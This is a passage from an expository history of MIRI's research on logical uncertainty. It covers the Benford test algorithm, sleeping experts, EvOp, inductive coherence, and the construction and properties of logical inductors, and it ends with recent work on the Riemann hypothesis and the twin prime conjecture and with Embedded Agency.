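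The margin in the third condition is about how far a biased coin's observed frequency of heads would drift from its true probability. For any one program, it shrinks about ninefold as m goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Longer programs get a wider margin because there are so many of them that some will select lucky streaks. The paper proves that if coin tosses decided which sentences were true, the sequence would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The claim that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern is only a conjecture, but any other fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law would serve just as well.

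An algorithm passes the *generalized Benford test* if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern.

### An algorithm that searches for the right comparison

According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the Los Angeles group worked on the problem for about six months and repeatedly failed to find anything that passed. Garrabrant wrote up one failed attempt, based on Solomonoff's method, because its failure was surprising. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that works.

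To assign a probability to sentence number N, the algorithm considers every candidate probability P from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. It also considers every pair of programs X and Y that are shorter than log N bits and accept N within the time limit. X represents a *reference class*, a set of sentences to compare this one with. Y represents a challenge, a narrower selection that might have a different frequency. For each combination, the algorithm does the following:

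1. It goes through the sentences numbered up to N that both X and Y accept, and tries to prove or refute each within time T(N). It stops at the first one it cannot settle.
2. If it has settled Q sentences, and a fraction F of them are true, it gives the combination the penalty max(K(X), |F − P|√Q / (K(Y)√(log log Q))), where K is a program's length in bits.

The K(X) term penalizes complex reference classes, and the other term measures how badly P fits the record. For each P and each challenge, the algorithm uses the reference class with the lowest penalty. It then scores each P by its highest penalty across the challenges and returns the P with the lowest score.

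Suppose 30% of the sentences in some class are true and the challenge is 10 bits long. For P = 0.5, the misfit term is about 1.3 after 10,000 settled sentences, 12 after a million, and 117 after a hundred million. For P = 0.3, it stays bounded if the class is an irreducible pattern.

The proof that the algorithm passes the generalized test uses the program Z that recognizes the irreducible pattern. If P is close to p, the algorithm can use Z as the reference class against any challenge. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, the frequency under any challenge then stays close enough to p to keep the penalty at or below some constant C. If P differs from p by a fixed amount, the proof uses Z as the challenge. Any reference class longer than C bits has a penalty above C. Only finitely many are shorter, and the sentences that each of them shares with Z have a frequency that approaches p,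 so the misfit eventually exceeds C for these too. For large enough N, the algorithm therefore does not choose this P.

This gives a formal way to decide which claims are similar to the one at hand, a question that Good's theory left open. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* describes the method as choosing a simple reference class that passes tests for randomness, because another class is then unlikely to give a better prediction. The running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The N⁴ factor comes from having up to N candidates, N reference classes, N challenges and N sentences to check, so assigning a probability to the thousandth sentence could take a trillion simulations.

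Garrabrant called the algorithm "really hacky and ugly". This seems fair, since it tries every combination by brute force and its penalty is little more than the margin in the test's definition, turned into a score. Garrabrant also disliked the problem's setup, in which the algorithm assigns a probability to only one sentence at each step.

The algorithm considers each numbered sentence only once, so one can track the probability it assigns to a sentence A only through equivalent sentences later in the list, such as "not not A" and "not not not not A". If A is provable, these sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the probabilities the algorithm assigns them approach 1. If A is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC neither proves nor refutes, the algorithm can never settle any of the equivalent sentences. A reference class containing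 only those sentences therefore provides no record for comparing candidates. The algorithm's answer may then depend on which other classes include them, and those classes can change as N grows. The paper leaves open whether the probabilities converge.

### Experts that may abstain

In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm at a seminar in Berkeley. It uses *sleeping experts*, which are predictors that may abstain. For example, a predictor that specializes in digits of pi can abstain on questions about primes. The questions a predictor does answer serve as a reference class.

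One common way to score such experts is to treat a sleeping expert as if it had given the average probability of those awake. Suppose three experts each have a weight of 1/3. One gives a sentence probability 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and the third is asleep. The average of the two awake is 0.7. If the sentence turns out to be true, the method multiplies each awake expert's weight by its probability divided by 0.7. Their weights become about 0.43 and 0.24, and the sleeping expert's weight stays at about 0.33.

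Garrabrant noticed that a variant of Solomonoff's method can do something similar if its hypotheses can look up the overall prediction, since a hypothesis can then abstain by repeating it. Chiang and Wyeth later proved bounds on this variant's losses in *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*, and argued that Solomonoff's original method has only a weak version of the same ability.

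### Learning when the answers come late

In December 2015 Garrabrant devised a stronger version of the Benford test, which the new algorithm failed. In January 2016 Garrabrant found a way to pass it using a lemma by Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) considered a program that learns to predict large computations from the results of smaller ones. The program may have to make many predictions before it learns whether any was right, and the delays keep growing.

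Their example of why this is difficult uses fair coins. Forecasters predict one coin once, the next coin ten times, the next a hundred times and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about that coin. The penalty for a prediction is the square of its error. An honest forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.25 each time. A gambler always gives heads a probability of 1, and loses nothing if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. After three coins there have been 111 predictions, and the honest forecaster has lost 27.75. If the third coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 11. The gambler does worse on average, but each new coin has so many more predictions than all the earlier coins combined that a single heads can put the gambler ahead.

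Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree, and counts a prediction only if the result of the last counted one was already known. Each coin in the example therefore counts once, and over 1,000 coins the honest forecaster's total loss is 250 and the gambler's is about 500. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best, after penalizing those further down its list. If one of the forecasters gives the best possible probabilities on some subsequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to that forecaster's.

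This can take an extremely long time. To count 1,000 coins, the forecasters in the example must make a 1,000-digit number of predictions. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes are random and that one of the forecasters is perfect. To apply it to computations, whose results are fixed, Garrabrant and colleagues needed a definition of randomness relative to fast programs, but did not know of a satisfactory one.

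The grant-maker Open Philanthropy collected expert opinions on this paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer found gaps in the proof but suspected it could be repaired with considerable effort. Another doubted that the gamblers were a problem, because the honest forecaster still does best on average over all possible coin tosses. It does, but a learner sees only one series of tosses and has to choose a forecaster based on that series.

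### Inductive coherence

In July 2015, at MIRI's first summer fellows program, Garrabrant defined a test for the other requirement, respect for logical relations. Garrabrant first called it *uniform coherence*, and the 2016 paper renamed it *inductive coherence*. It applies to a program that revises its probabilities in rounds. Let M_n(A) be the probability of A in round n. A sequence of sentences is *quickly computable* if some program writes the sentences in order and reaches the nth in time polynomial in n. *Inductive Coherence* has three conditions:

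1. The probability M_n of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If a sequence A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on is quickly computable, and the axioms prove that each sentence implies the next, then M_n(A_n) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true, then M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) approaches 1.

Suppose a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. Let A_n be "f(n) = 0", B_n be "f(n) = 1" and C_n be "neither A_n nor B_n". These sentences are easy to write for n = 1,000, even if running f on that input would take longer than the age of the universe. For large n, the third condition requires the probabilities of the three sentences in round n to add up to nearly 1. This prevents A_n and B_n from both having a probability of 0.9 in that round, which coherence in the limit alone would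 allow.

The condition also applies to provably equivalent sentences. If A_n and B_n are equivalent in this way, exactly one of A_n, "not A_n" and a contradiction is true, and the same holds for B_n, "not A_n" and a contradiction. The probabilities in each triple have a sum that approaches 1, so the difference between M_n(A_n) and M_n(B_n) approaches 0, even if the proofs of equivalence grow too fast for the program to find them in time. For similar reasons, if a fast program can list the theorems A_1, A_2, and so on, M_n(A_n) approaches 1. A sequence that repeats the same sentence forever is also quickly computable, so the program's probabilities are coherent in the limit.

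The deadline is a number of rounds, not an amount of time, and a single round may take exponentially long or worse.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

When Garrabrant posted the definition, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* listed it as an open question whether any program could satisfy it. By late August 2015 the series had a proof that one could, which it credits mainly to Benja Fallenstein. The solution modifies Demski's prior by drawing random programs (formally, Turing machines) instead of random sentences, with shorter programs more likely to be drawn. The process reads each program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of it. Otherwise, it discards the whole list.

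This matters for the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic, of which there are infinitely many. Soares (2016) points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that Demski's prior gives probability 0 to all of them being true together, because it treats them independently. But a single short program can print them all, and the process has some chance of drawing that program first, so the axioms together have a positive probability.

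In round n, the computable approximation starts with the first n axioms, draws about 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and looks for contradictions with proofs up to 2ⁿ in length. M_n(A) is the probability that this procedure keeps A. The argument that it satisfies the third condition is roughly as follows:

1. Some program prints the sentence "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true" for every n. Its length is fixed, so as n grows the procedure becomes almost certain to draw it.
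2. Everything this program prints is a theorem. Only an inconsistent list could contradict it, and the search eventually has enough time to reject any such list drawn earlier.
3. A program that prints only A_n has to specify n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits on top of a fixed number. Its chance on each draw is therefore about 1/n², times a constant. Ignoring the constant, for n = 20 this is 1 in 400, and there are about a million draws. The procedure is thus almost certain to draw A_n, B_n, C_n and their negations.
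4. The procedure keeps either each sentence or its negation. Because it has also kept the statement from step 1, it keeps exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n, and their probabilities add up to nearly 1.

For step 4 to work, the search also has to reject a list if it can refute both some sentence and its negation from part of that list. Otherwise the procedure might keep neither A_n nor "not A_n".

Calculating M_n exactly means going through every possible set of random programs. Round 5 uses 32 programs of 32 bits each, which makes 2^1,024 combinations. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected to this double-exponential running time. Soares answered that the aim was a theory of ideal reasoning, not a practical algorithm, and that earlier ideals could not be computed at all. This is a good defense of the running time, but not of the test itself. Another reviewer noted that inductive coherence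 allows a program to be certain of something it has not proved, provided it would correct any mistake with more computing.

### How each algorithm fails the other's test

MIRI announced the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays together in April 2016, in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. MIRI explained that the researchers had learned to obtain each property separately but found it difficult to get both at once.

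An inductively coherent program can still assign poor probabilities to the digits of pi. For large n, its probabilities for the ten possible values of the 10ⁿth digit must add up to nearly 1, but, as with Good's axiom, a groundless 0.91 for 7 satisfies this requirement just as well as 0.1. The modified prior has no particular tendency towards 0.1. If nothing else in the theory settles the digit, the procedure keeps either "the digit is a 7" or its negation, whichever it draws first. Which one it draws first depends on the lengths of the programs that print these sentences, not on how often 7 has come up among the digits already computed.

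The algorithm for the Benford test has the opposite weakness. If "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" both form irreducible patterns, its probabilities for them will eventually add up to no more than 1, because the frequencies of two claims that are never true together cannot add up to more than 1. But this reasoning does not apply to sentences that the axioms do not settle. The algorithm could assign 0.7 to both the continuum hypothesis and its negation, or keep changing both probabilities forever, without violating its theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise saw no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for "this computation outputs 1" and "it does not output 1" to add up to about 1.

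Soares did not find either paper especially compelling alone, but he was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two problems seemed incompatible. One obvious combination, using the Benford algorithm for sentences that the axioms settle and a coherent prior such as Demski's for the rest, cannot be implemented because, as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains, there is no way to determine which sentences the axioms leave open. It would otherwise give every individual sentence a sensible limit without affecting the irreducible patterns, which contain only sentences that the axioms settle.

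The April announcement ended with the question of whether one algorithm could have both properties. In February, while walking to work, Garrabrant had already found a single criterion that implied both a coherent limit and success on the Benford test, but MIRI had not yet decided whether to make it public.

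## Logical induction, 2016

In February 2016, Garrabrant had the idea of treating probabilities as prices and asking whether a gambler could get rich by betting at them. The gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees the prices each day, and chooses when to bet. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* explains that one type of gambler can make unlimited profits from an algorithm that fails the Benford test, and another type can do so from an algorithm that is not coherent in the limit. An algorithm that no such gambler can beat must therefore pass the Benford test and be coherent in the limit.

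It was not obvious that such an algorithm could exist, because it has to set prices that account for the gamblers' bets, the bets depend on the prices, and a sentence can refer to its own price. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true. A gambler can profit at every possible price by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the buyer gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the seller keeps the whole price.

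Taylor was the first to see that the problem could be solved by allowing only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices. A gambler who shifts gradually from buying at 49 cents to selling at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between. The same day, Garrabrant and Taylor proved that some market withstands all such gamblers, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both the Benford test and coherence in the limit. The group spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, although the first algorithm already had nearly all the properties of the final one. MIRI published *Logical Induction* in September 2016.

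### Theorems, prices and traders

The definition begins with a *deductive process*, which produces theorems slowly. Each "day" is one step of the process and may take any amount of computing time. On day n the process has a finite list of sentences, and it never removes one. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Their standard example is the list of all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters.

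A *market* is a computable sequence of prices. Each day it gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any one day, so a finite list can hold them all. The list contains what a reasoner believes that day, which is different from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen or sixteen ones is.

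A *trader* is a program that bets. On day n it has time polynomial in n to write a strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into numbers of shares to buy or sell. The permitted operations, such as addition and multiplication, keep the formula continuous. One simple strategy trades an amount equal to the difference between the prices of A and "not not A". If A costs 60 cents and "not not A" costs 70 cents, it buys 0.1 shares of A for 6 cents and sells 0.1 shares of "not not A" for 7 cents. The payoffs cancel whether A is true or false, so the trader keeps 1 cent.

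A trader may hold shares for a long time before the deductive process reveals whether they pay. To value them in the meantime, Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if everything on that day's list is true in it and its labels follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may be logically impossible. Until the list settles a digit of pi, for example, the digit is a 3 in some plausible worlds and a 7 in others. Plausibility resembles Hacking's personal possibility, but it depends on a list of sentences instead of a person's knowledge.

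In each plausible world, a trader's holdings have a definite value. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Roughly, the trader risks a limited amount and can make an unlimited profit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Hacking's tickets on such sentences might never pay, but logical induction avoids this problem by valuing shares in each plausible world. Suppose a market prices both the continuum hypothesis and its negation at 70 cents, as the algorithm for the Benford test might have done. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.40 and owes exactly $1 in every plausible world, for a gain of 40 cents. The trader can exploit the market by repeating this trade every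 day, even though neither share will ever pay out.

### A trader who sells sevens

Suppose that on day n a market always charges 50 cents for "the nth decimal of pi is a 7", and that the deductive process settles each of these sentences four days later. A trader sells one share on day 1, another on day 5 once the first is settled, and so on every four days. The first ten bets are on decimals 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 37, which are 1, 9, 3, 7, 3, 2, 3, 7, 2 and 1. The trader gains 50 cents on each of the eight that are not 7s and loses 50 cents on each of the two that are, so it ends up $3 ahead. The furthest it is ever behind is 50 cents, on day 1, in the worlds where the first decimal is a 7.

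If, in the long run, one in ten of the decimals the trader bets on is a 7, the trader gains an average of 40 cents per bet and its total grows without limit. A total that grows this way has a lowest point, so the trader's losses are bounded and it exploits the market. Yuan noted in 2016 that nobody had proved that the digits of pi occur equally often, but the argument holds as long as 7s make up less than half of these decimals by some fixed margin.

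Waiting for each result matters when the delays keep growing, because a trader that sold a share every day would have more and more unsettled shares. Its losses would grow without limit in the plausible worlds where all the unsettled digits are 7s, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

The trader's bet also has to vary continuously with the price. It could sell a full share at 30 cents or more, nothing at 20 cents or less, and a proportional amount in between, such as half a share at 25 cents. At a price of 50 cents, it behaves as before. Other traders can sell when the price is just above 10 cents, and others can buy when it is just below. The price would have to approach 10 cents to withstand all of them.

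However, 10 cents is the wrong price in this example. A program can compute the nth decimal of pi in time polynomial in n, so another trader can work out the digit before betting. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must therefore approach $1 for the 7s and 0 for the other digits. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, at position Ack(n,n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Under the usual definition, Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. They proved that the price approaches 10 cents if no efficient betting strategy can find a subsequence of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs noticeably from one in ten. They extended the result to sequences whose truth values come in ever larger clusters, like the coins that EvOp had to predict.

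### How the algorithm sets its prices

The construction starts with a single trader and looks for prices at which the trader cannot gain anything. Suppose the trader bets on one sentence and buys 2 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. An adjustment rule then adds the number of shares bought to the price. At 50 cents the trader buys 0.2 of a share, which moves the price to 70 cents. At 70 cents it sells 0.2 of a share, which moves the price back to 50 cents. At 60 cents it doesn't trade, so the price stays the same.

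With many sentences, a list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence, and the adjustment maps each point of the cube to a point in the cube. If the adjustment would push a price above $1 or below $0, the program sets the price to that limit. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. At that point, the trader does not trade in any sentence whose price is strictly between $0 and $1. It may still buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, but neither trade can make a profit.

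The theorem does not provide the point, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...).

This way of setting prices would work poorly if a trader had unlimited money. A trader that bought "1+1=3" at any price would keep the sentence's price at or near $1 forever. The construction therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's bets whenever they could lose more than its remaining budget in some plausible world. If a copy has $1 left and its bet could lose $4, it can make only a quarter of the bet. The copies of the trader that buys "1+1=3" run out of money one after another.

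The last step merges all the traders into one. No program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program if it exceeds the time limit the polynomial sets. The resulting list includes every polynomial-time trader. The merged trader sums the bets of each trader k under each budget b, scaled by 2^(−k−b). It includes one more trader each day, so its bets are always computable.

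The copies with budget b can lose at most b dollars each, so the merged trader can lose at most

Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = $2.

If any trader exploited the market, its contribution to the merged trader's profits would grow without limit. All the other traders together could lose at most $2, so the merged trader's profits would also grow without limit. But the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader gains less than $1 in total, which means no trader exploits the market.

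By the same calculation, a trader can win up to about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before the guarantee takes effect. If the seller of sevens were tenth on the list (k = 10) and had a budget of $5 (b = 5), this would be $98,304. At a profit of 40 cents per bet, the market could keep charging 50 cents for about 246,000 of the seller's bets without contradicting the proof. If the seller were thousandth on the list, the number of bets would have more than 300 digits.

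### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues compared their result with seventeen requirements that earlier researchers had proposed for good reasoning about logic. They traced many of these to Good, Savage, Hacking and Gaifman. They traced others to a wider group, including the mathematicians Blaise Pascal and David Hilbert, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued that a solution would need the theory of how hard computations are.

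| | Requirement | Earlier source | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program can compute the probabilities | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 2 | They are coherent in the limit | Gaifman, 1964 | Yes |
| 3 | They are approximately coherent before then | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 4 | Without better information, a claim gets the frequency of similar claims | Savage, 1967 | Yes |
| 5 | Of the claims given 80%, about 80% are true | Pascal | Yes |
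| 6 | The reasoner is non-dogmatic | Carnap, 1962 | Yes |
| 7 | A consistent theory with infinitely many axioms has a positive probability | Demski, 2012 | Yes |
| 8 | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts as well as Solomonoff's universal prior | Solomonoff, 1964 | Yes |
| 9 | Conditional probabilities approximately obey Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 10 | The reasoner knows its own beliefs | Hintikka, 1962 | Yes |
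| 11 | It expects its future beliefs to be more accurate | Hilbert, 1902 | Yes |
| 12 | No one can make a Dutch book against it in practice | Hacking, 1967 | Yes |
| 13 | It satisfies the Gaifman condition | Gaifman, 1964 | No |
| 14 | The algorithm is efficient | Aaronson, 2013 | No |
| 15 | It chooses what to think about | Savage, 1967 | No |
| 16 | It gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Soares and Fallenstein, 2015 | Unclear |
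| 17 | A new theory gains support from old evidence | Glymour, 1980 | Unclear |

Some of the attributions are generous. For example, Good saw that a limited reasoner needs weaker axioms, but he took the probabilities from a person's judgment rather than a program.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth requirements, and proved that the ten in between follow. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what makes reasoning about logic good, much as the Dutch book argument supports the probability axioms by deriving them from a single idea. The argument is persuasive because many of the ten proofs work the same way, by showing that some simple trader can exploit prices that persistently violate the requirement.

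For instance, suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. They can prove it for any particular input by tracing the program's run, though this may take a very long time. A trader can buy a share of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents on day n, and wait for the deductive process to confirm it before buying another. If such prices kept appearing, the trader would gain at least 5 cents each time with less than $1 at risk. The price on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the deductive process takes much longer to confirm the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

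Another trader trades shares in each of the three possible outputs. If their prices add up to $1.10, it sells one share of each and keeps 10 cents, because exactly one of them will pay $1. The sum of the prices on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if nobody can predict the output. This is the third condition of inductive coherence, and a logical inductor also satisfies the other two. The simple algorithms for inductive coherence and for the Benford test had seemed incompatible, but both properties now followed from the same rule about betting.

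Logical inductors also handle sentences about their own prices. Suppose each day a new sentence states that its own price that day is below 50 cents. The prices of these sentences approach 50 cents, and come so close that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of it they will fall on. The reasoner in MIRI's 2013 work on self-reference behaved similarly, but it was logically omniscient, whereas a program can compute a logical inductor's prices.

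### Why the Gaifman condition fails

The proof that logical inductors are non-dogmatic uses a trader with $1 to spend. Suppose the axioms never refute a sentence A, but its price falls towards 0. The trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but it collects an unlimited number of shares. A remains true in some plausible worlds, where the value of these shares has no upper limit. The price of A therefore cannot approach 0 in a logical inductor.

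This trader also makes the Gaifman condition fail. Let F(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms". If the axioms are consistent, they prove F(n) for every particular number n, and the price of each F(n) approaches $1. But by Gödel's second theorem, they do not prove "for every n, F(n)", which states that they are consistent. The negation of this general statement therefore stays true in some plausible worlds, and the trader keeps its price from approaching $0. So the price of the general statement cannot approach $1, however many instances the process confirms.

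Sawin and Demski had shown in 2013 that no algorithm could satisfy the Gaifman condition while keeping the other properties. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the condition and accepted a reasoner that still gives some probability to nonstandard numbers. It learns to predict that a particular computation will not find a contradiction in arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. This seems reasonable, since many mathematicians would also be more cautious about the second claim, but someone who wants a reasoner to become certain of general laws by checking cases will need a different approach.

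### Efficiency and the choice of what to think about

The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search. To test one candidate list of prices for 100 sentences, it checks the merged trader's gains under all 2^100 combinations of truth values, and it may have to test a great many lists. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they aimed for theoretical clarity instead of speed, and described the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

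A user also cannot direct the algorithm to a question that matters. It runs through its list of traders in a fixed order and prices whatever sentences they bet on. Unlike Horvitz's medical program, it does not weigh the benefit of more computing against the time and resources it takes. "Logical Induction" therefore gave no new answer to Savage's question about the effort of thinking, which is the fifteenth of the paper's requirements.

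In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield argued that this left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is how mathematicians arrive at reasonable degrees of belief in a conjecture. Following Polya, he thought much of this comes from analogy. Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn from an analogy if an efficient program can list pairs of corresponding sentences that are usually both true or both false. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies between fields of mathematics take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program can presumably use it to trade, and the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as those guesses. This is a strong guarantee, but it does not help anyone find the procedure.

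The sixteenth requirement, a question that had come up earlier in decision theory, is to reason about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Mathematicians can say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, although strictly everything follows from a contradiction. An agent of Dai's kind needs the same ability to consider outputs that it will not return. The seventeenth requirement comes from the philosophy of science, where Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980. Garrabrant and colleagues thought logical inductors were relevant to both problems but did not claim to have solved either.

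### Hacking's opponent and the polynomial-time trader

Garrabrant and colleagues called Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory" but considered their own approach similar in spirit. Both approaches weaken the Dutch book argument by restricting the opponent. Hacking required the opponent to know no more than the bettor, and Eells objected that this made the standard depend on what each person happened to have noticed. Logical induction limits every trader to polynomial time, regardless of what the reasoner knows. A trader can add up ten prices or compute the nth decimal of pi on day n, but it doesn't have time to compute a digit whose position is given by the Ackermann function.

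The polynomial-time limit is somewhat arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it partly because it is mathematically convenient, and noted that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would produce "dumber" logical inductors that run faster.

The more important change is in what the opponent must achieve. Hacking's opponent must guarantee a profit from the prices posted at one time. Suppose someone prices 7 at 91 cents for a distant digit of pi and each of the other digits at 1 cent. The prices add up to $1, so an opponent who cannot calculate the digit has no guaranteed profit, and Hacking's axioms allow these prices, as Good's did. A trader, by contrast, can bet on one digit after another and may lose some bets as long as its total losses stay within a bound. By selling a share of 7 at 91 cents each time, it gains an average of 81 cents per bet. The criterion therefore rules out groundless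 confidence that both earlier theories permitted.

The logical induction criterion rules out a mistake only when the mistake keeps recurring. Like Hacking's axioms, it allows someone to be 98% sure of one answer to a binary multiplication for no good reason, as long as this is a single case. The criterion also does not protect against an opponent who exceeds the time limit. A bookmaker who has somehow calculated a digit at an Ackermann position can still buy the right ticket for 10 cents and collect $1.

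### No guarantee for any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on a finite number of days, such as setting every price to 0 on day 23. The theorem also allows arbitrary prices for the first 10^100 days, because a trader could make only a finite profit from them. This is the most serious objection to treating the criterion as a definition of good reasoning, since someone placing a bet tomorrow needs good probabilities by then. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed may do better than the criterion requires, but they left the relation between its running time and its accuracy as an open problem.

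"Logical Induction" proves one limit that applies to every logical inductor. The price of a theorem eventually stays above 99 cents, but no program can calculate in general how long this will take. Suppose a program could, for this and every narrower margin below $1. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for one margin after another, whether the price was still too low after the calculated day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price approaches some value below $1, so one of the checks eventually shows this. This procedure would distinguish theorems from all other sentences, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

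Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with two conjectures that mathematicians believed without proof, the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture. The first is now a theorem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had verified it. If the deductive process were a database of such proofs, the Riemann hypothesis would now be true in every plausible world, and its price would have to approach $1.

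The twin prime conjecture is still open. Zhang originally proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and other mathematicians reduced this bound to 246 in 2014. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon describes rapid improvements in 2026. Julia Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240 without AI, one AI company built on her work to reach 212, and another reached 186. The statistician Weijie Su of OpenAI, who obtained the bound of 186 with an AI model, says in an interview by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that this result is still far from a proof of the conjecture. Even assuming another unproved conjecture, the existing method has reached only 6, and Su says that finer calculation alone cannot be expected to lower the bound to 2.

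Someone who simply extrapolated from 246 to 186 might become much more confident in the twin prime conjecture, while someone who knew about the obstacle near 6 would probably change their mind very little. A logical inductor's prices would eventually reflect any such pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. But the definition of a logical inductor permits any price for the conjecture today, and nobody can run the algorithm for long enough to see what price it would reach. Garrabrant and colleagues had asked how much Zhang's bound should raise confidence in the conjecture, but their theory does not provide a number.

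## How attention shifted at MIRI after 2017

In 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues presented a short version of "Logical Induction" at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, philosophers and economists. The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, omits the proofs and lists only the twelve of the seventeen requirements that logical inductors meet. Garrabrant and colleagues still called their theory "a partial solution" and conceded that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

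Suppose someone proves that A implies B. A Bayesian who conditions on this can work out the new probability of B in one line. The logical induction algorithm instead searches for a new set of prices, and the new price of B is whatever that search returns, so it is hard to explain why the price rose by five cents and not by ten. Over the next few years, Demski worked on a clearer account of how a proof should change a belief than Garrabrant and colleagues had given, while MIRI was moving its main effort to other research.

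### One part of a larger problem

In late 2018 Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what was missing from the theory of rational agents. It compares Alexei, an imaginary agent whom standard Bayesian theory describes, with Emmy, who is in the same position as any real agent. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He may be unsure which game it is, but his mind can hold every game he might be playing, so he always knows what a given game would do next. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and her own choices are among the facts she has to predict.

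The survey covers decision theory, models of the world that fit inside a small mind, trust between an agent and its more capable successors, and conflict between an agent's own parts. Logical uncertainty is one open problem among several about models of the world. Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction "an early attempt" to extend Solomonoff's method of prediction to mathematical uncertainty. They list three gaps that bear directly on it:

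1. Agents need *logical counterfactuals*, a way to reason about what would happen if they did something that they can prove they will not do.
2. Nobody knew how to combine Dai's updateless decision theory, which relies heavily on a fixed Bayesian prior, with beliefs that change through thought.
3. An agent that does not update by Bayes' theorem may act on Tuesday against the plans it made on Monday, and there was no general way to prevent this.

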